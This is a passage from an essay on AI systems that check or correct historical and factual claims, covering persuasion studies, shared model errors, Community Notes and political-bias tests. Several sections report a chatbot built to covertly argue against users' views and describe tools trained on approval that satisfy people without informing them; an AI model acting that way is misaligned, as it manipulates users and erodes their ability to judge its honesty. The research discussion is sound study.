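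AI can also be more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders on British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than they did. Its advantage seems to come from making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then.

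The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think that their conversation partner had made things up. A corrector that returns a long list of supposed errors could therefore convince readers even if the list is wrong. However, the effect of a single conversation had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later.

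In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support in a hypothetical vote by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a finer scale detected a small shift. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group's support by 21 points.

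The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage conversations about basic income, but 40% of the group never had one that mentioned it and so never encountered the hidden arguments. Among people who did, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's. Users also rated this chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to recommend it.

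A slanted corrector would have an easier task, because its users bring up the subject themselves and expect it to find fault with what they have read. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced assessment or quietly favoured social media. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign and half that of the open argument. About 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can change opinions when the subject is sure to come up. An AI that rewrites a textbook wouldn't need to persuade students to reject another account, since they would see only its version.

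### Shared errors and scattered errors

Suppose five AI systems each judge whether historical claims are true, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are right about a given claim is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

Five copies of one system always agree, so their majority is right only 80% of the time.

The difference is even larger for mistakes that nobody notices. Out of 1,000 claims, each system gets about 200 wrong, whether the five systems are independent or copies. Five independent systems would all be wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000, so on nearly every mistake at least one would disagree, which gives people a reason to look again. With five copies, nobody would see a disagreement about any of the 200.

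Models from different companies share some, but not all, of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

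How many independent opinions is a panel of models worth? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula, in which *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine models from seven companies had an error correlation (*r*) of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the panel above about 2.6 votes. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings that most people didn't choose.

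Models also share mistakes on questions with firmer answers. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among people. For 98% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84%, and the best single model on 91%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong, but it did find some open-ended ones, and checking a history book is an open-ended task.

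None of these tests focuses on history, where models could have a larger or smaller share of their errors in common. An official standard that every developer had to meet would be another cause of shared errors.

### Mill on silencing an opinion

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". Anyone who suppresses an opinion as false must be certain that it is false, and Mill thinks nobody is entitled to that certainty. He adds that a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth, and that if nobody challenges a true opinion, people hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it.

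Mill's argument about infallibility can apply to an AI corrector even though it forbids nothing. For Mill, people assume infallibility when they decide a question for others without letting them hear the other side, not when they merely feel sure of something. An AI does this if it replaces a passage without showing the original, even if a library still has the old version. It doesn't do this if it flags "nuclear explosion" in an account of Kyshtym, because the reader can see both the phrase and the objection.

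Mill also worried about social pressure, which "kills no one, roots out no opinions" but leads people to hide what they think. Writers who know that every reader's AI will flag a claim may leave it out, even if they still believe it.

A widely used corrector would also weaken one of the best reasons for trusting a belief. Mill thinks we can rely on an opinion if everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has succeeded. If most potential critics ask the same AI whether their objection is sound, a lack of objections is much weaker evidence that the opinion is true. Mill's argument is weakest where nothing can be said for the other side, as in his example of mathematics. The calculation that revealed the origin of the elliptic-curve seeds is a similar case.

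### A corrector built in 1900

If engineers in 1900 had built a corrector from the educated opinion of their day, it would have fixed many wrong dates and misquotations. It would also have enforced the racist consensus that Novick describes among white historians about the Civil War and its aftermath.

In 1935 the Black historian W.E.B. Du Bois published *Black Reconstruction in America*. He defended the Southern governments that Black voters had helped to elect after the Civil War, and credited them with founding public schools. Historians did not broadly accept much of his case until the 1960s. An AI system that corrected claims to match the historical consensus of 1900 would have marked his book as full of errors, and anyone who checked that verdict against the leading authorities of 1900 would have found that they agreed with it.

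Researchers have now built models that resemble this imaginary corrector. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) compares talkie with a modern model on twelve moral questions, and the two took opposite sides on ten. The researchers chose contested questions, so the models might disagree less often about morality in general. The results agreed in direction on only five of the eight questions they checked for historical consistency.

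Other models also absorb the values of their sources. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) is a model trained on pre-modern Chinese texts, and its developers warn that it reproduces views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy that are offensive today. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth report in *History LLMs* that models restricted to old texts reproduce a period's moral judgements more reliably than modern models told to imitate it. Even a few decades make a difference. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules"* (2025) describes models trained further on novels from a single decade, whose portrayal of women in leadership roles rose from 8% for the 1950s to 22% for the 2010s.

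These models are imperfect records of their period. Talkie could identify the US president in 1936, so some later text must have slipped into its training, as Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913*. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* objects that such models reflect the archives that survive, not the minds of past people. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* found that the characters talkie produces tend to have well-off, literate professions, such as physician or journalist. This is a serious problem for anyone using talkie to study what the public thought in 1930, but it makes talkie more like the imaginary corrector, which would also have learned from the people who got into print.

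The engineers could have updated their corrector as scholarship changed, but scholarship would have changed more slowly if historians had used the corrector to decide what to write and publish. Yudkowsky proposed avoiding this problem by building an AI around what people would want if they knew more.

### How a mistake could become permanent

A belief or value is locked in when it becomes very hard to revise because the means of questioning it have weakened. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, use a mathematical model to show how AI could cause lock-in.

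In the model, people estimate an unknown number, such as the death toll of a famine. Each person keeps collecting imperfect evidence, and would get closer to the truth by relying on that evidence alone. But they also consult an AI that learns from their beliefs. They treat its answer as independent evidence even though it partly repeats their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

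Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and *b* the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally trustworthy as one's own. Each time beliefs travel from the people to the AI and back, the echo of earlier beliefs is multiplied by:

*n* × *a* × *b*

If this multiplier is below 1, the echo dies away and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early mistakes outweigh the new evidence and the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81, and after ten round trips the echo has shrunk to about an eighth of its original strength. With both weights at 0.12, the multiplier is 1.44, and after ten round trips the echo has grown 38-fold.

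This result depends on the model's assumptions that people never talk to one another and never realise the AI is repeating their opinions. Qiu and colleagues point out that people may give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion could work against lock-in. Claude showed such an ability when its discovery about the elliptic-curve seeds contradicted what people remembered. Grokipedia's citations of itself are a small example of the opposite, because they support its claims with its own output.

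The researchers also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and an authority that learned from their views. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one extreme by the end. But the same model played everyone, so this is weak evidence about real people.

The researchers then measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in more than 800,000 conversations with ChatGPT's models. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of three model updates, as it would if newer models were feeding people's ideas back to them. But when the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, the decline was statistically significant on only two of six measures. They aren't certain what caused the drops, and people can discuss a narrower range of subjects without changing their beliefs.

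Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes two ways that tools for finding the truth could do lasting damage. One is *epistemic misalignment*, in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone detecting it. This is most likely on questions where developers have no known answers to test against, such as whether a history selects its facts fairly. Developers might instead train the tool on whether people find its answers helpful, and it could learn to satisfy people without informing them. The ratings that Costello and colleagues collected from GPT-4o's users make this plausible, because training on them would have favoured the arguments for conspiracy theories.

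*Trust lock-in* means that people keep relying on an untrustworthy tool because it is already popular and recommends itself. This can happen without anyone planning it. People could get used to an early, mediocre fact-checker before better ones exist, which Forethought considers the main danger for tools that track misinformation. Epistemic misalignment would make the problem worse, since people might ask a subtly biased tool whether they should replace it.

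### The case for a shared corrector

People relied on shared sources long before AI existed. Millions learned history from the same few textbooks, newspapers printed the same agency reports, and the white historians of 1900 reached their consensus without AI. It is therefore fairer to compare a shared AI with textbooks and Wikipedia, whose errors also reach many people, than with a society of independent thinkers.

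Readers can argue with a model, which they can't do with a textbook. They can ask for its sources or for the best case against its answer. This is an advantage, but this kind of system has out-argued champion debaters, so losing an argument to one is weak evidence that the reader was wrong.

Leaving errors uncorrected also does harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers are right about 70% of disputed facts on their own and 95% with a shared AI. Readers who rejected the AI because everyone would share its errors would make six times as many errors themselves. For dates and quotations, rejecting the AI is usually a mistake, because the documents that could expose a shared error still exist and anyone who doubts the AI can check them. For interpretations of the past, people don't agree on what it would mean to be right 95% of the time, and a dissenting book like Du Bois's may be the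 first sign that the majority is wrong.

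## Can AI help correct errors without becoming the sole judge?

An AI can look for errors without deciding which of its corrections people see. The largest working example is Community Notes, a program on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes, with sources, under posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes too while only people rate them, and X began doing this in September 2025.

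### How Community Notes chooses what to show

If X showed the notes with the highest average rating, whichever side had more volunteers could win every dispute. It instead looks for notes that people rate well even though they usually disagree. *Community Notes by X* explains that a rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. A program then predicts each rating from four parts:

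predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency measures how generously someone rates notes in general. Nobody enters raters' politics into the program. It searches for the numbers that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, and people who rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that these viewpoint numbers closely match politics, with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right. The last part of the formula accounts for the approval a note gets from its own side, and X shows the note only if its helpfulness is still high after that.

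In this invented example, 90 left-wing raters (viewpoint −1) and 10 right-wing raters (viewpoint +1) rate two notes. The overall mean is 0.4 and every rater's leniency is zero.

| | Partisan note | Note that both sides rate well |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the left | 1 | 0.85 |
| Average rating from the right | 0 | 0.85 |
| Average rating from everyone | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
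| Note's helpfulness | 0.10 | 0.45 |

For the partisan note, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.10 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.4 + 0.10 − 0.5 = 0 on the right. For the other note, it gives 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85 on both sides. X's published threshold for helpfulness has been about 0.40, so only the second note would appear, although the first has the higher average.

The program also pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, and this matters most for notes with few ratings. In a simplified version, a note with *n* ratings that would otherwise score *d* gets:

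*n* × *d* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *k* is the strength of the pull. If *k* is 5, the second note scores 0.43 with 100 ratings but only 0.30 with 10, so it stays hidden until more people rate it.

After accounting for viewpoint, the program gives careful and careless raters equal influence over a note's score. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) criticise this in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* and propose a version that should need fewer ratings and be harder to manipulate. Manipulation is a concern because Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* lists a report on a pro-Conservative influence operation within the program.

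### What happened when AI began writing notes

AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all Community Notes on X from September 2025 to March 2026, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. By June 2026, a single AI writer was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. X's own team built that writer and describes it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

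This writer starts with posts that users have questioned or requested a note on. One model predicts which posts could get a note that is displayed. Two versions of Grok, one with extra training on which past notes people found helpful, then research each post and draft up to three notes apiece. Other models discard the weak drafts. After submitting a note, the system monitors the early ratings and deletes the note if it is likely to fail.

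It is harder to say whether AI writes better notes than people do. R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes were displayed, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But AI writers may only write about posts that users have already flagged, where a note is more likely to be welcome, while people can write about any post.

Li and Bakker compared AI-written and human-written notes on the same posts. Their AI writer published 1,614 notes over three months, and 13% were displayed, compared with 18% of the human notes. This comparison was unfair to the AI because people had usually written first and their notes had collected more ratings. When the researchers counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score (0.21 against 0.18), but the share that would be displayed did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

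The AI's advantage also depended on the rater and the subject. On the scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and centrist raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The advantage was large for health and conspiracy theories and negligible for AI-generated content. The researchers think their system works best where authoritative sources exist. If so, it should do better on the date of a treaty than on the causes of a war.

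People can still reject AI notes, but that gives them less power than it may seem. Of the posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42% had notes only from AI, so raters were choosing between an AI's correction and none. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI accounts that dominate the program. X can't display a note without the raters' approval, but its choice of models and training affects which errors they vote on. Human writers partly make up for this, since another 30% of the posts had notes only from people.

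### Agreement is a different standard from truth

The notes that X displays seem mostly accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. The more common failure is that no note appears. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in October 2026 that 93.1% of the false claims it checked about the US midterm elections had no note (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). X doesn't display a true note if one camp rejects it, which often happens with notes about elections.

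A false note can be rated helpful by both camps if they share the mistake. Suppose someone in 1935 had written a note under Du Bois's *Black Reconstruction* saying that the book contradicted accepted history, and white historians from the North and South had rated the note. Many on both sides would have found it helpful. The program can correct for a division only if it shows up in the ratings, and the profession had too few Black historians for the division between them and white historians to show up.

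Raters also judge whether a note is helpful, which isn't quite the same as whether it corrects an error. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ended its professional fact-checking program in the United States and adopted notes with a similar rule. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, people who have disagreed about past notes must agree on a new one before it appears. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote under this system. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that the amateurs behaved differently from professionals.

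Losing professional fact-checkers could also make the notes worse. Miller and colleagues cite research finding that volunteers tend to build on professional fact-checks when they address common false claims.

### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help a group write a statement that all its members accept. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind tested such a system in Britain and published the results in *Science*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that political decisions get their legitimacy from free and equal discussion.

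In one experiment, each member of a small group privately wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then rated and criticised the leading statement, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the AI is better than professional mediators.

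The members decide whether to endorse the statement, but the system does not check facts. A group divided over the American Civil War might agree that its causes were "complex", which is less informative than saying that slavery was central. The method is better suited to deciding what to do, such as whether to move a monument, than to establishing what happened.

One of its creators, Michiel Bakker, later worked on Community Notes, including the field test with Li. Miller and colleagues describe a related system that combines several proposed notes on a post into one, though its developers tested it only with recruited participants. Indicator now tracks notes on X that AI and people write together.

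### Tests of political even-handedness

In late 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of whether their models treat political views alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics, for example one from a Democratic perspective on healthcare and one from a Republican perspective. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three things: whether both were equally thorough and well supported, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the model refused. These are the scores on the first:

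| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from an angry liberal version through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

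- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

A score of 0 means no bias and 1 means extreme bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

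OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand were political, nearly 10% of the political answers could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

Mirrored requests are good at exposing double standards, but they miss any fault that affects both answers equally. If a model writes one essay for removing Confederate monuments and one for keeping them, the pair could get full marks even if both contain the false claim that most of the monuments went up just after the war. A model can also argue both sides equally well on request and still favour one side when left to choose which facts a textbook should include. OpenAI's test leaves out web search, so it can't detect a biased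 choice of sources, and Anthropic's mainly covers current American politics.

The developers are grading their own models, since each company wrote the questions, defined the faults, supplied the grader and trained its models towards a similar ideal. Anthropic reduces this problem by publishing its test for others to run and checking Claude's grades against GPT-5's. The two models agreed 92% of the time on even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they make the same mistake. They can also apply the standard differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked.

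A test's design can affect the score as much as the model does. Phan and colleagues tested whether models used similar framing and rhetoric for opposing subjects, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 39.3% before their consistency training. Anthropic's table covers different models, but the gap is large enough that a buyer should ask what a score of 95% measures.

### Tools that have mostly not been built

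Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* outlines five tools to help people judge claims for themselves. They are design sketches that Forethought hopes others will build. The last column lists the closest things people already use:

| Proposed tool | What it would provide | Closest existing thing |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Context beside misleading content anywhere online | Notes on X and Meta's platforms |
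| Rhetoric highlighting | Flags on sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent a cited work | Single audits, such as Claude's of *Modern Times* |
| Reliability tracking | A speaker's track record on a topic | PolitiFact's records of politicians |
| Tests of epistemic virtue | Evidence that an AI avoids bias, flattery and manipulation | The developers' even-handedness tests |
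| Provenance tracing | Where a claim came from and how robust it is | Footnotes, and links in AI search results |

Provenance tracing would leave the most to the reader's judgment. Suppose five histories give the same death toll for a massacre. If an AI tool finds that four of them copied the fifth, and that the fifth relied on one newspaper report, the reader learns that the figure has one source instead of five. The tool doesn't have to decide whether the newspaper was right. The tool would fail if a source is in an archive that nobody has scanned, or if an author copied without saying so.

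Highlighting rhetoric requires much more judgment than checking a sentence against the work it cites. Someone has to decide whether "social costs" is a misleading phrase for mass death, and highlighting every such phrase could steer readers as effectively as rewriting the text. The tool would be safer if it only checked citations, because readers can compare a sentence with its source themselves.

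Tests of an AI's intellectual virtues would be more credible if outsiders ran them. In its earlier piece, Forethought suggests that independent evaluators check whether an AI contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences, and whether it answers one question but evades another that differs only in its political implications. They could also test whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing it with the AI. This test could catch a model that misleads people with true but selective facts, which mirrored requests can miss. It needs questions with known answers, so it would work for the events of the Russian Revolution but not for whether the revolution was justified.

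Forethought thinks certain laws could help too, such as a ban on paying developers to make their AI favour you. It is more cautious about banning AI from stating blatant falsehoods. Such a ban could be good if it were judged reasonably and limited to clear cases, but very bad if it were used to push political agendas.

### Rival accounts and false balance

An AI can give the main competing accounts with the evidence for each and let the reader decide. In 1982, such an answer about the Urals would have included Medvedev's account of an explosion and the ecology papers behind it, the minor incidents that Los Alamos favored as an explanation, and the Oak Ridge analysis. The reader would have seen the true account, though they might still have chosen a wrong one.

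The usual objection is that this creates false balance by making a weak view look as credible as a strong one. Holocaust deniers, for instance, would welcome a section of their own. Experiments support the concern. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts took each side of various economic questions. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which experts nearly agreed from those on which experts were divided.

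One reply is that an AI should give several views only where informed people disagree. Anthropic takes this approach, asking Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This rule excludes Holocaust denial, but in 1935 it would also have excluded W. E. B. Du Bois's *Black Reconstruction in America*, which challenged the prevailing view among historians.

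Another reply is that the AI can state how much support each account has. But Koehler's participants saw the numbers, and the paired comments still misled them. Giving the better-supported account more space may work better than giving both equal space and adding a number.

A third possibility is to include a minority account if it rests on evidence that the majority has not answered. Medvedev's ecology papers met that test because his critics had no good explanation for so many contaminated lakes. Holocaust denial fails it because historians have answered its claims in detail. Someone still has to judge whether an answer is adequate, but that is a narrower question than which account is true. Readers can check the judgment if the AI shows both the evidence and the reply.

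### Audits by models from different countries

An editor could give the same passage to an American, a Chinese and a French model, in more than one language, and ask each to list errors and omissions. A person could then investigate where the lists differ. For example, if a passage on the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 gave no death toll, one model might list that as an omission while another listed no omissions.

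Disagreements among AI models are more useful than the answer most of them give. Models from different companies share many errors, so their agreement is not enough reason to stop investigating a claim.

Choosing models by nationality helps only if it brings in different assumptions. Chinese state media can affect an American model's answers in Chinese, and a Chinese model's answers on the death penalty can resemble an American liberal's. An editor would do better to choose models whose answers to similar questions have differed before. The studies of national bias found such differences, but they didn't test whether comparing models makes a history more accurate.

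### Edit histories and appeals

Some bad corrections will get through under all these arrangements, so people need a way to find and reverse them. A useful edit history would record the original wording, the new wording, the evidence, the model and its instructions, and the person who approved the change. Wikipedia already keeps old versions of its articles and the editors' names or account details.

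X publishes the Community Notes algorithm along with the notes and ratings. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) uses this material to show that notes appear slowly, and says public criticism of the delays led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method. People outside X could not have measured the delays as well without the data.

A record is of little use if nobody has to act on a complaint. Grokipedia accepted suggestions for five months without deciding any of them. An effective right of appeal needs a deadline, a written reason, and a judge other than the model that made the correction. The European Union's Digital Services Act similarly requires social media platforms to let users challenge the removal of a post, and bars platforms from settling the complaint by automated means alone. A public count of successful appeals would also help users notice when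 a tool has become unreliable, which would make trust lock-in less likely.

The main difficulty is paying people to review appeals. If an AI made 500 corrections to each of 1,000 history books and readers appealed 2% of them, there would be 10,000 appeals. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. A publisher that can't afford this can still have the AI flag passages instead of replacing them, so that the original wording stays on the page until someone reviews the objection.
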